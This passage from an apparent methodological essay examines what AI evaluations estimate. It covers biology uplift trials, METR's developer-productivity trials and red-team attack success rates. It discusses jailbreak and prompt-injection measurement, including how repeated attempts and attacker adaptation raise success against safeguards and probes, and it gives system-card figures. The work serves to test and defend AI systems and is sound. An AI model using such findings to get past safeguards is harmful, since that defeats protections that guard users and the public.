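The choice between the effect of access and the effect of use doubled the result in the invented trial earlier, but it hardly matters here. Only two people in the AI group never opened the tools, and four of the 69 controls who answered a survey about it admitted using AI. Dividing the 13.6-point effect on cell culture by the difference in use between the groups, about 92 percentage points, would raise it to roughly 15 points. But "use" here includes very light use. Some participants barely touched the chatbots, while one processed 1.4 million tokens, the word fragments that language models work with.

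Twenty-five people, 13 in the AI group and 12 in the control group, left early or attended fewer than 35 of the 39 sessions. The main analysis counts whatever they achieved, which is the treatment policy strategy that the plan promised. The published counts show this, because the main analysis credits four of the 25, two from each group, with passing the cell-culture task. The team describes the 25 as "non-completers" in the main analysis because they didn't complete the programme, and the term doesn't mean that they were all scored as failures, as they would be under a composite strategy.

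The plan departs from ICH by listing withdrawal from the study as an intercurrent event. Recording no success after someone withdraws amounts to assuming that they would have failed if they had stayed. This assumption probably changed little, because losses were nearly equal and there were few completions in either group. It would matter more in a trial where many people succeed in the final weeks.

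### What changed before unblinding

Active Site made several changes between registration and unblinding. It had registered a two-proportion z-test, which relies on an approximation that fails when successes are rare, and switched to Fisher's exact test once it knew that few people had succeeded. This switch did not change the estimand.

After the study ended, the team also cut the yield required for success in the virus task to a fifth of the original figure, because the supplies it had provided limited what anyone could produce. This changed the estimand, since the virus task is one of the three in the primary outcome. The analysts were still blinded, so they couldn't have picked the new threshold to favour one group. Under the old threshold, at most nine people would have completed all three tasks.

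The team had already made two other amendments. On the second day, after many participants had failed a preliminary pipetting exercise, it added an easier pass mark that let them move on, and it admitted everyone else to the next tasks after ten days. It also relaxed a requirement in the cloning task before anyone had submitted a sample. The primary outcome kept its registered name, but by unblinding, its definition of success was easier to meet than the registered one. Blinding was the safeguard against a self-serving choice in the late change to the virus task, since registration had not kept the definition fixed.

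### Several results from one trial

The same 153 people produced results that look inconsistent until each is matched to its target.

| Analysis | Result with AI, compared with controls | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Core tasks, everyone randomised | Ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | Effect of access on completing all three tasks |
| Core tasks, pooled model | Ratio 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) | The same effect, estimated with data from all five tasks |
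| "Typical" task, pooled model | Ratio 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) | Effect of access on one task outside the study, for new participants |
| Cell culture, everyone randomised | 68.8% against 55.3%, P = 0.059 | Effect of access on passing this task |
| Cell culture, per-protocol | 79.7% against 62.5%, P = 0.025 | Difference among people who kept attending |

Limiting the cell-culture analysis to regular attenders moves the P-value across 0.05, but the estimate hardly changes. The ratio goes from 1.25 to 1.28, and the difference from 13.6 to 17.2 points. The excluded people mostly failed in both groups (two of the 13 with AI passed, as did two of the 12 without it), so removing them widens the gap. Both P-values come from one-sided tests for a benefit from AI. The team did not adjust them for testing several tasks, arguing that each task measures a separate skill. For a reader who wants to limit false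 positives across the whole set of tasks, P = 0.025 is weaker evidence than it appears.

The two groups in the per-protocol comparison may also no longer be alike, since AI may have kept some struggling people coming. The near-equal losses are reassuring, but they don't show that the same kinds of people left each group. According to the trial's methods section, the per-protocol set is meant to estimate the effect under ideal adherence. But adherence required only attendance and at least one recorded interaction with the assigned tools or a training event. Someone who attended every session and asked a chatbot one question would qualify, so the result isn't the effect of using AI diligently.

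The pooled results come from a Bayesian model that the team fitted after the main analysis because so few people had completed the core sequence. The model estimates an effect for each of the five tasks but pulls the estimates towards one another, assuming that AI helps with related tasks to a related degree. It also accounts for differences in skill between participants. The ratio of 0.79 is based on nine successes. The model also uses the separate task results, and because the AI group did better on four of the five tasks, the model's estimate for the core sequence is 1.32. The two estimators have the same target, but one gives a ratio below 1 (no effect) and the other a ratio above it. Their ranges overlap almost completely, so the data don't rule out either estimate, though anyone who accepts the model's assumption should prefer its narrower range.

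The 1.42 estimates a different quantity, because the team used the model to predict results for people and tasks that were not in the study. This treats the five tasks as a sample from a wider family of similar tasks, although the researchers chose them. Under the model, the probability that AI helps at all with a new task from that family is 85.5%. This is consistent with the primary result, because AI could make a single task somewhat easier without enabling many novices to finish three hard ones in eight weeks. Both ranges have an upper limit of 2.62 by coincidence.

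The effect of AI on an individual task can also be defined in more than one way. Participants could attempt virus production only after succeeding at cell culture, and they chose how to divide their time. About 18% of the AI group and 12% of controls succeeded at virus production, but some of that gap may exist because AI helped more people reach the task. The team says that such features limit causal inference about individual tasks. They do limit estimates of how much AI helps with the task itself, but randomisation still supports an estimate of the total effect of AI access on ever completing the task, which includes any help in reaching it.

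People with AI passed the cell-culture task about six days sooner on average (P = 0.02). For this estimand, the team used another strategy and stopped counting a participant's time when they left, which targets the time people would have taken if nobody had left. This works only if those who left would have progressed like those who stayed. The choice of summary also matters. On the pipetting exercise, the difference in average time to success gives the P = 0.36 quoted earlier, while a one-sided log-rank test, which compares the two groups' progress over the whole study, gives P = 0.016.

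The team's broadest claim is that AI users got further even when they didn't finish. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked across four tasks. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, describes a "positive trend" and gives the count as 16 out of 17, which matches the number of steps in the three core tasks. Such counts overstate the evidence, because anyone who reaches the last step of a task has passed the earlier ones, and an early lead tends to persist. The counts also depend on how a step is defined. Ten people in each group passed the registered milestone for virus production, but the AI group was ahead at that stage in the later breakdown, which used a more lenient cut-off.

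Active Site publicly ranked its outcomes in advance, so its abstract reports the null result first and labels the 1.4-fold estimate as post hoc. Without that ranking, the team could have announced that AI significantly improves cell culture among committed participants, or that it cuts six days off the work. The team reports that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so the null result is weak evidence against a modest relative effect.

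### METR's 2025 trial

Becker and colleagues randomised tasks instead of people. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks from those projects, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed for each task. When it was, developers could use any AI tool or none, and they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 tasks between February and June 2025.

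The paper states its estimand as a formula:

S = E[completion time with AI allowed] ÷ E[completion time with AI disallowed] − 1

Tasks took an estimated 19% longer when developers could use AI. The developers had forecast that AI would reduce the time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had reduced it by 20%.

The trial fixed its list of tasks before randomization, so AI could not easily inflate the outcome. Other field studies have counted lines of code or code submissions, which can rise because AI writes wordier code or developers split their work into smaller pieces.

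The formula specifies a ratio of average times, but the regression that produced the 19% uses the logarithms of the times. It therefore estimates a ratio of geometric means, which give very long tasks less influence. The two ratios agree if AI scales the whole distribution of times by a single factor, but can differ widely otherwise. Suppose two tasks take 1 and 4 hours without AI, and half an hour and 8 hours with it. The average rises from 2.5 to 4.25 hours, a slowdown of 70%, but the geometric mean stays at 2 hours, so the regression would find no change. A project that pays by the hour needs the ratio of averages, because its labor costs depend on total hours.

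In the trial, the simple ratio of average times showed a slowdown of 34%, while the regression estimated 19%. Becker and colleagues attribute the gap to chance, because the tasks with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder, judging by the forecasts, and the regression corrects for that. The correction is legitimate because the forecasts were made before the tasks were randomly assigned. The two figures also use different kinds of average, which could account for some of the gap. Other versions of the regression gave similar slowdowns, so the direction of the result doesn't depend on this choice of analysis.

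The trial estimates the effect of allowing AI, not of using it. In the labelled screen recordings, developers prompted no model in 16.4% of the tasks where AI was allowed, and used AI in 3 of the 54 tasks where it wasn't. The estimand covers only finished tasks, because an unfinished task has no completion time. Developers accidentally failed to get to 13 tasks, split almost evenly between the conditions, and deliberately dropped another 24, most often because the tasks proved too hard. The slowdown was 21% among developers with no accidental omissions.

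Even the confidence interval depends on the population. If these 16 developers are the whole population of interest, the uncertainty comes from their tasks. If they stand for developers in general, another 16 might have produced a different estimate, and resampling developers as well as tasks gives a somewhat wider interval.

### When developers refused the control condition

One participant in the first trial later told the researchers they were unlikely to join another because they didn't want to give up AI for half their work. Such reluctance had become a serious problem by the next trial, which began in August 2025 and included 57 developers, ten of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). With AI allowed, tasks took 18% less time among returning developers (interval −38% to +9%) and 4% less among new recruits (interval −15% to +9%). METR called the data an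 unreliable signal of AI's current effect and began redesigning the study.

More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common.

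Randomisation can't correct for this, because it happens only after a developer has submitted a task. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours unaided, and AI would save half an hour on six of them and six hours on each of the other four. Across all ten, AI would save 27% of the 100 hours. If the developer withholds the four tasks that AI would speed up most, the trial would measure a saving of only 5%. That estimate is correct for the six submitted tasks, but it covers only work that people are still willing to do without AI. As the tools improve, that set shrinks towards the tasks where AI helps least, so the estimate could stay flat while the effect on developers' work grows.

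In the first trial, developers had to submit each task before learning its condition. This protected the outcome but contributed to the problem, because developers could hold back any task they didn't want to risk doing without AI.

Unfinished tasks pose a different threat because they arise after randomization. Some developers were less likely to complete tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one completed none of them. If the abandoned tasks were the slow ones, the remaining tasks would make work without AI look faster than it is, biasing the comparison even for the tasks in the study. METR judged this problem less severe than the missing developers and tasks. It also found that people who run several AI agents at once struggle to say how long any one task took, which makes the outcome measure less reliable.

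METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speedup. The argument is plausible, but it relies on developers knowing which tasks AI would speed up, and in the first trial they forecast a speedup when AI actually slowed them down. METR acknowledges that self-reported speedups can be quite unreliable. The shift from a 19% slowdown to an 18% time saving also doesn't measure AI's progress over those months, because the two figures come from different groups under different conditions. The first covers all 16 original developers. The second covers the ten who returned, who were paid a third as much and chose their tasks more selectively.

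Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, noted that people were nonetheless circulating the result as an 18% productivity boost. This description ignores METR's warning and the interval, which includes zero. It also confuses time saved per task with productivity, since taking 18% less time per task means completing about 22% more tasks per hour.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to estimate the speedup for the original population by adjusting for missing tasks and developers, and arrives at about 20%. Its author deliberately chose values that lean towards high speedups, and presents the figure as an exploration of selection, not a best guess. The data contain no times for tasks that developers never submitted, so any figure for the full population depends on assumptions.

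METR's proposed redesigns would measure slightly different things. Shorter, better-paid experiments would keep the original target and might bring back the missing developers. Assigning fixed tasks would stop developers from withholding any, but the result would apply to tasks that METR had chosen. Randomising developers, rather than tasks, to work with or without AI would also remove the choice between tasks, but more developers would refuse to take part and the estimate would be less precise. It would change the treatment too, from AI on one task to AI for all of a developer's work. The effect of that treatment may be closer to what a company wants to know, because some developers told METR that they take on different kinds of task when they have AI agents.

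Biology trials could run into the same difficulty. Active Site had to exclude anyone who refused randomisation, and its novices accepted eight weeks without chatbots in the summer of 2025. As more students come to rely on AI, those who accept such terms may become less typical.

### The case for description

In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, the Los Alamos researchers prefer a detailed record to a statistical test. They argue that people differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and that success is too hard to measure, for formal hypothesis tests to make sense. Laboratory studies will usually be too small to have much statistical power, and they take weeks or months, so nobody can repeat them for every new model. The researchers also think regulators and designers don't currently face a go/no-go decision that calls for a single answer.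 They want studies to record the mistakes people make at each stage and to treat observers' notes as an outcome as important as the numbers.

A test would have told the researchers little, because each group had only five people. On the first attempt, three people with ChatGPT completed the work, compared with one with the internet alone, a gap of 40 percentage points. The one-sided test that Active Site used would give P = 0.26. The gap also depends on the definition of success. With a second attempt allowed, four people with AI and three controls completed the work, which reduces the gap to 20 points, although the text mentions only one additional control success where the table of individual results shows two. If the final laboratory check must also confirm the product, the counts fall to three and two, and the gap is still 20 points. One person's result changes a group's success rate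 by 20 points. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, sometimes with writing prompts, so the treatment included some human advice.

Observation, by contrast, led the researchers to a possible safeguard. During early trials with a version of ChatGPT that accepted video and speech, they noticed the invented equipment details mentioned earlier, such as red buttons that didn't exist. They concluded that failures are likely when a novice uses an AI system to help operate a machine, and that developers might reduce misuse by having models refuse to explain how to operate common laboratory equipment. An average success rate would not have suggested this. But descriptions can also go out of date quickly. The problem seemed to disappear when the team switched to o1, whose users complained instead about long and overly detailed answers.

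The argument is strong against reducing a study to one verdict, but researchers can estimate an effect without giving a verdict. Active Site's interval of −9.9 to 6.9 points would be just as informative without a P-value. Differences between people make the estimate of an average effect less precise and are a reason to say whose average it is, but they don't make it impossible to estimate. The Los Alamos paper itself describes its results as "consistent with skills-based uplift occurring", a causal claim that only the control group supports.

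The claim about go/no-go decisions is also doubtful. OpenAI's framework, described earlier, requires someone to judge, before release, whether a model has crossed a threshold. With a rich description but no estimate, that person has to guess how large the effect is.

Instead of a power calculation, the researchers propose a rule of thumb that sets the AI group's size at about one divided by the chance that an attacker gives up after a failure. If a determined attacker has a 1% chance of giving up, the group should contain at least 100 people so that the study can detect uplift that occurs about 1% of the time. But with 100 people and a 1% chance for each, the probability of at least one such case is only 63%. Raising it to 95% takes about 300 people. A single success in the AI group also doesn't show that AI caused it, since the same person might have succeeded without help.

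They also want tasks that almost nobody in the control group can complete, because a study can't detect uplift if everyone succeeds anyway. They suggest making tasks harder with tight time limits or incomplete supplies. The risk is that the tasks become too hard for both groups. In Active Site's trial, nearly everyone in both groups failed the core tasks, which left nine successes to analyse. Adding obstacles also changes the outcome in the estimand, so it is justified only if the attacker in question would face similar obstacles.

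The pilot's most useful idea for defining estimands is a segmented task, in which everyone starts every stage, even if they failed the one before. Researchers can then define and register a separate effect for each stage and still observe how people go wrong. Active Site could not separate the effect of AI on virus production from its effect on reaching that stage. The stage effects have a narrower meaning than they may appear to, because participants who failed the previous stage start the next one from a sound position that the researchers provide. An attacker working alone gets no such help, so a study of that threat also needs the effect of AI on completing the whole sequence without the researchers' help.

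## What does a red-team success rate estimate?

Most red-team evaluations measure how an AI system behaves under attack, not what people can do with it. Developers and researchers use the resulting attack success rate to claim that one model is safer than another, that a safeguard works, or that a new attack method is better than an old one.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that the rates often don't support such claims, because they either estimate different quantities or measure the right quantity badly. Their examples come from jailbreaking, which means getting a model to comply with requests its developer wants it to refuse. The argument applies to any kind of attack because it is about how testers count successes.

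### Criteria, goals and conditions

Chouldechova and colleagues treat a success rate as an estimate of the probability, *a*, of achieving a goal drawn at random from the distribution of attackers' goals. To define this probability, a team writes a threat model that states which responses count as harmful, what that distribution is, and under what conditions attackers work, such as how much they know about the system. The team must also say how it combines several attempts at the same goal.

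A team can't observe any of this directly, so it uses stand-ins:

| What the threat model defines | What the team uses instead | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria for a harmful response | A judge, which may be a person, a simple rule or another model | The judge flags harmless responses or misses harmful ones |
| Distribution of attackers' goals | A list of test requests | Many requests on the list are harmless |
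| Conditions of attack | The attacks that the team runs | Real attackers have more or less time, skill or information |

Two rates are worth comparing only if they meet two requirements. The first, which Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence, is that comparing the two underlying probabilities would support the claim being made. Comparing three-year survival on an old treatment with two-year survival on a new one fails this requirement, however large the trial. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate accurately measures its own probability.

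Comparisons between types of harm often fail the first requirement. If a model complies with more of the test requests about adult content than about crime, the reason may be that whoever wrote the requests chose milder ones about adult content. If both sets were samples of what real users ask, the comparison would show which kind of harmful request the model more often carries out in ordinary use.

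Test conditions can affect a red-team success rate as much as the model does. VentureBeat reported prompt injection results from the system card (a technical report published with a model) for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material the system reads. In a coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, with extended thinking on and no added safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Opus 4.6 therefore has no single success rate for these attacks. Kaur (2026) makes the general point in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a harm rate depends on the model, the attack procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling together, so a team can change the rate without changing the model.

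### One attempt or many

The name "attack success rate" suggests a share of attacks, but testers usually report the share of goals they achieved. Many count a goal as achieved if any one of several attempts succeeded. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All K attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^K

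If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p = 0.01, the probability of at least one success in K = 392 attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K ≈ 0.98. A team could therefore report a success rate of 1% or 98% for the same system and the same attack, depending on whether it reports the rate per attempt or the probability of at least one success in 392 attempts.

The example uses 392 attempts because Huang and colleagues (2023) gave their own method that many. They reported success rates of 0.89 for their method and 0.31 for an established one, tested on the same model, and concluded that theirs was more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the new method succeeded if the best of 392 responses to a request passed the judge (eight responses under each of 49 settings), while the established method got one response per request. The 0.89 therefore estimates a best-of-392 probability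 and the 0.31 a one-shot probability. Huang and colleagues' method may still be better, but comparing these two figures can't establish that. A fairer test would have given both methods 392 attempts.

Chouldechova and colleagues then checked how much repetition achieves without a jailbreaking method. Chu and colleagues (2024) had compared 17 jailbreaking methods, giving each about 50 attempts per request, with a baseline in which they sent each request once, unaltered. On one of the most resistant models, the baseline succeeded on 31% of requests and the best method on 88%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 unaltered requests to that model 50 times each, using a setting that makes responses more varied, and at least one response was judged a successful jailbreak for 83% of them. They used a different judge, so the 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable. Still, most of the best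 method's apparent advantage could come from having 50 attempts instead of one. Most of the other methods scored below 60% on this model, so they may do worse than repetition.

The formula needs care when goals differ in difficulty. Suppose a model always complies with 20 of 100 requests and never with the other 80. Its one-shot rate and its best-of-49 rate are both 20%. If it instead complies with every request 20% of the time, the one-shot rate is still 20%, but the best-of-49 rate is over 99.9%. Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in an experiment. Changing the model's settings left the one-shot rate at around 0.2, except at the extremes, but raised the best-of-49 rate. The changes gave many requests a small chance of success where it had been practically zero, without raising the average, and over 49 attempts that small chance became a large one.

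Putting an average one-shot rate into the formula therefore gives too high an answer whenever difficulty varies. Figures for Claude Opus 4.5 from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, show how large the error can be:

| Attempts | Reported success rate | Rate if every goal were equally hard |
|---|---|---|
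| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% |

More than a third of the goals remained unachieved after 100 attempts. A team can't calculate a best-of-100 rate from the one-shot rate and has to measure it directly.

The right number of attempts depends on the attacker. If a company bans an account after one suspicious request, the one-shot rate applies. If an attacker can retry freely, a best-of-K rate fits better, with K set by the attacker's patience or budget. A business whose AI agent reads thousands of web pages a day may care most about the expected number of breaches, which is the one-shot rate multiplied by the number of attacks the agent encounters.

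"At least one success" can mean two things when a team tests several attacks. Suppose one attack works only on the first half of a list of goals and another only on the second half. The success rate is 100% if an attacker can try both attacks on every goal, but 50% if the attacker must choose one attack and use it throughout. Chouldechova and colleagues found the label "Top-1" attached to both quantities in well-known papers, and they often couldn't tell from a paper or its published code how the rate was computed.

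Success rates based on different numbers of attempts can sometimes still show which model is more resistant. Anthropic, which ran the comparison itself, notes in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that single attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, more than the 2.0% that attackers achieved against Opus 5 with fifteen attempts. These are different estimands, but a best-of-15 rate can't be lower than the one-shot rate for the same goals, so we can still conclude that Opus 5 resisted this set of attacks better. With fifteen attempts against each model, the rates were 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.0% for Opus 5.

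### Judges and test requests

Even if two rates have matching estimands, the judge can distort them. The size of the distortion depends on the judge's true positive rate (TPR), the share of harmful responses that it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR), the share of harmless responses that it flags by mistake. If each goal gets one attempt, a fraction a of the responses are harmful and the judge flags TPR × a of the total. The remaining 1 − a are harmless, and it flags FPR × (1 − a) of the total. Adding the two gives

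expected success rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that are equally vulnerable, each with a true rate of 0.5. The judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. The rest of the table follows from their published figures, scaled to 1,000 responses per system:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 0.76 | 0.90 |
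| False positive rate | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Harmful responses flagged, of 500 | 380 | 450 |
| Harmless responses flagged, of 500 | 80 | 150 |
| Correct verdicts, of 1,000 | 800 | 800 |
| Measured success rate | 0.46 | 0.60 |

System B looks much less safe only because the judge flags its responses more readily. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy for each system would not reveal this, because the accuracy is the same for both.

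If the team knows both error rates, it can solve the formula for a:

a = (measured rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

For System A, this is (0.46 − 0.16) ÷ 0.60 = 0.5, and for System B it is (0.60 − 0.30) ÷ 0.60 = 0.5. To learn the error rates, the team needs experts to label a sample of responses from each system, which few jailbreaking studies do. The correction also makes the estimate less precise. Dividing by 0.6 increases the sampling error by two thirds, and any uncertainty about the error rates adds to that.

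False positives distort a success rate most when real successes are rare. If a system never responds harmfully, the expected success rate per attempt equals the judge's false positive rate, and the error grows with repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, independently each time, it would report success on 98% of goals after 392 attempts at each, even though the system never responded harmfully. Best-of-K rates therefore need a judge with a far lower false positive rate than one-shot rates do. In its tests of browser use, Anthropic has a program check whether the attack had its intended effect, which should be more reliable than asking a model whether a response seems harmful.

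Judges do disagree about real systems. Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) used two judges to score the same kind of attack on two of Anthropic's models. Their rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%, reversing the ranking. Andriushchenko and colleagues also noticed that Claude 2.1 had a distinctive way of responding safely that both judges often misclassified as harmful, which rarely happened with other models.

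The list of requests can be just as misleading. Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 0.80 against two OpenAI models for requests about political activities, which they said OpenAI's policy prohibited. Chouldechova and colleagues checked all ten requests in that category and found that complying with one would clearly violate the policy and complying with two clearly wouldn't. The other seven were borderline, often because they asked whether the model could do something instead of asking it to do it. A high success rate on such a list may only mean that the model answered reasonable questions.

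Developers also revise their criteria. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports the share of long conversations in which the model behaved appropriately throughout, so one bad reply makes the conversation a failure. For influence operations, such as running networks of fake citizens online, Anthropic replaced the old test with sixteen new scenarios of ten conversations each, and now counts partial help towards a harmful outcome as harmful. A model could therefore score worse than its predecessor did a year earlier without behaving any differently. Anthropic includes scores for older models and warns that they may differ from those in earlier cards, so readers should compare models within one card. It also tells readers not to compare scores between types of harm, because each has its own grading rubric. Chouldechova and colleagues urge the same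 caution about requests of unequal difficulty.

### Descriptive and causal rates

A single success rate is descriptive, like a benchmark score. The difference in success rate between two models given the same attacks can be read as the effect of replacing one model with the other, but we can't tell from it which of the many differences between the models is responsible.

The success rate becomes part of a causal estimate when a team runs the same attacks with a safeguard off and on. The team can observe both potential outcomes of an attack by resetting the system between runs, which nobody can do with a participant in an uplift trial. The team therefore does not need to assign attacks at random, but it may need several runs in each condition because the system's responses vary.

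Anthropic published several such comparisons in the Opus 5 card. The table shows its results for prompt injection in coding environments, with extended thinking on. An automated attacker from Gray Swan made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. The safeguard was a set of probes that inspect incoming material before the model acts on it.

| Model | Successful attempts, probes off | Successful attempts, probes on | Scenarios breached, probes off | Scenarios breached, probes on |
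|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.18% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 2.09% | 23 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 0.09% | 7 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.41% | 8 of 40 | 11 of 40 |

The measured effect of the probes depends on whether Anthropic counts successful attempts or breached scenarios. For Opus 4.8, the probes cut successful attempts by 70% but breached scenarios by only 35%. For Mythos 5, they cut successful attempts slightly, from about 36 to about 33 in 8,000, while the number of breached scenarios rose by three. That rise is probably due to chance, since a few lucky attempts can breach a few more scenarios. A developer that reported only one of these measures could make the same safeguard look strong or weak, depending on which it chose. Anthropic reports both and defines them under the table. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's earlier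 card for Opus 4.8 was unusual in breaking the results down by the setting in which the model works.

A fixed set of attacks also leaves out how attackers respond to the safeguard. Suppose attacks succeed 30% of the time without a safeguard, and the same attacks succeed 5% of the time with it. If attackers then study the safeguard and adapt, the rate might rise to 20%. The safeguard lowers the success rate by 25 percentage points for attacks designed without it in mind, but by 10 points once attackers have adapted. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security. In the coding tests, the tool had practised on the same 40 scenarios but against an earlier set of models, so it was very familiar with the tasks but less so with the models under test.

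Anthropic calls the threat model behind these tests "deliberately permissive", since real attackers usually don't know the details of their target and risk detection with every attempt. The rates may therefore overstate the danger from ordinary attackers, but they aren't an upper limit, because a skilled human might find something the tool missed. There are also few scenarios. Even if they were a random sample of real coding work, 13 breaches in 40 would be consistent with a true rate from about 20% to 48%.

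The choice of comparator matters as much here as in an uplift trial. In tests of browser use, Anthropic compared its models with no added safeguards against the same models in "auto mode", its strongest set of protections. Professional red-teamers' attacks succeeded in 29.7% of attempts against unprotected Mythos 5 and in none against Mythos 5 in auto mode. This comparison estimates the combined effect of all the protections. But the product, Claude Cowork, always runs with the probes on, so a customer deciding whether to turn on auto mode needs to know how much it adds to them. The published table doesn't report that.

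### RAND's randomised red teams

A red-team exercise can also estimate AI's effect on people if the organisers randomly choose which teams of mock attackers get AI. It is then an uplift study with the mock attackers as participants. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an early example that RAND ran.

Twelve teams of three researchers played malicious groups planning a biological attack. Three teams worked on each of four scenarios. One of the three had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two language models, which the report calls LLM A and LLM B. Every team had seven weeks to write a plan, with a limit of 80 hours per person. Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored the plans for feasibility from 1 to 9. Each plan's viability score was the geometric mean of its biological and operational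 scores, so a plan with one high score and one very low score still rated poorly.

The study randomised teams, which suits a setting where members share everything they learn. Its main estimand, although the report doesn't use the word, is the difference in average plan viability between teams given one of the two models and teams with the internet alone.

Teams with a model averaged 3.30 and teams without one averaged 3.52, a difference of −0.22 (P = 0.64). Teams using LLM A scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only teams, and teams using LLM B scored 0.56 lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. No plan scored in the range the experts called satisfactory. If RAND had reported a success rate with "satisfactory" as the threshold, it would have been zero in both groups.

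With four teams in one group and eight in the other, the result is very uncertain. The published scores imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1.2 to 0.8 points, so the study can't rule out a benefit of nearly a point. Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that differences between the teams probably mattered more than access to a model. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned that the design was too limited for the findings to be considered conclusive.

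The choice of outcome also mattered. In one scenario, the team with LLM A scored 1.5 points higher than the internet-only team on operations and 3 points lower on biology. On the combined score, which was the geometric mean of the two, it was 1.2 points behind. An ordinary average would have put it 0.75 points behind. Mouton and colleagues had a good reason to use the geometric mean, since an attack needs both parts to work, but it makes the result depend heavily on a plan's weaker half.

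RAND's main conclusion goes beyond its estimand. Mouton and colleagues write that planning such an attack was beyond the capability of the summer 2023 models they tested. But LLM A refused many of its teams' detailed questions, and most of those teams said they had fallen back on the internet. The trial therefore estimated the effect of access to models with their safeguards in place. A finding of no effect could mean that the models lacked the necessary information or that their safeguards kept them from providing it. To separate these explanations, RAND would have needed another group using models with the safeguards off, as Active Site's participants later did.

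RAND ran three extra teams with different backgrounds, all with access to a model. One, made up of people experienced at getting around safeguards, produced the highest-scoring plan of all 15. No team with the same background worked without a model, so this result isn't evidence that AI helped. Only four experts scored the plan, without the group discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Judging from the chat logs and interviews, the team seems to have owed its biology score to careful reading of academic papers.

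### Searching for failures

Much red-teaming has the simpler aim of finding out whether a system can fail in a particular way. One reproducible example is enough to show that it can, and the developer can start work on a fix without knowing how often the failure would occur. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this kind of work from their requirements, calling it a type of existence proof, and note that it can reveal problems nobody had thought to look for.

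Such a search may even go better without a fixed target. Good testers follow hunches, change tactics when something looks promising and stop when they have found what they need. All of these habits would bias an estimate of a rate. Mouton and colleagues wanted red-teaming to become more systematic but still warned against standardising it too far. They argued that real attacks often differ from the ones planners expect, and that defences built around a short list of threats can leave a system open to others.

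An unsuccessful search is much harder to interpret. Kaur calculates how far a result should shift someone's belief about whether a system responds harmfully to 1 in 1,000 test prompts or to 1 in 2,000. If 520 prompts produce no harmful response, the odds in favour of the higher rate are multiplied by 0.77. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely would now give the higher one a probability of about 43%, which is a small change. If exactly one prompt produces a harmful response, the odds are multiplied by 1.54, which raises the probability to about 61%. When the harm is rarer, a result with no failures shifts belief even less. If the higher rate is still double the lower one but is below about 1 in 72,000, even 100,000 prompts without a failure can't halve the odds.

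Clean results are more informative about common failures. If the choice is between rates of 1% and 0.5%, then 520 prompts should produce about five failures or about three, and finding none multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.07. Kaur correctly describes this clean result as stronger evidence than a single failure, but the description is easy to misread because one failure in 520 prompts also favours the lower rate, multiplying the odds of the higher one by 0.15. This arithmetic does not apply to whether a system can produce a certain output at all. One reproduced case nearly settles that question, unless the judge was wrong, while a clean result provides little evidence about it.

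A search still needs a definition of failure, or testers will argue about whether they have found one. Its findings also can't rank systems, because the number of failures found depends on how many people looked and for how long. A common next step is to turn the discoveries into a fixed test and measure how often its attacks succeed against each system. That test will tend to be hardest on the systems the testers originally attacked, because its attacks were developed against them. In the benchmark where Opus 5 scored 2.0%, Anthropic marks Gemini 3.1 Pro's results as not directly comparable for this reason, since that model was one of the targets in the competition that supplied the attacks.

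## What does registering the target in advance prevent?

A team that has defined its estimand can still swap it for another after seeing the results. Suppose a trial finds that AI access makes no difference to whether people complete a task but improves their written plans. The team could present the plans as its main outcome, and no outsider would know that it had designed the trial around completion. The team could do this without being dishonest, because researchers who have seen the data can easily come to believe that the outcome with the clearer result was the more important one all along.

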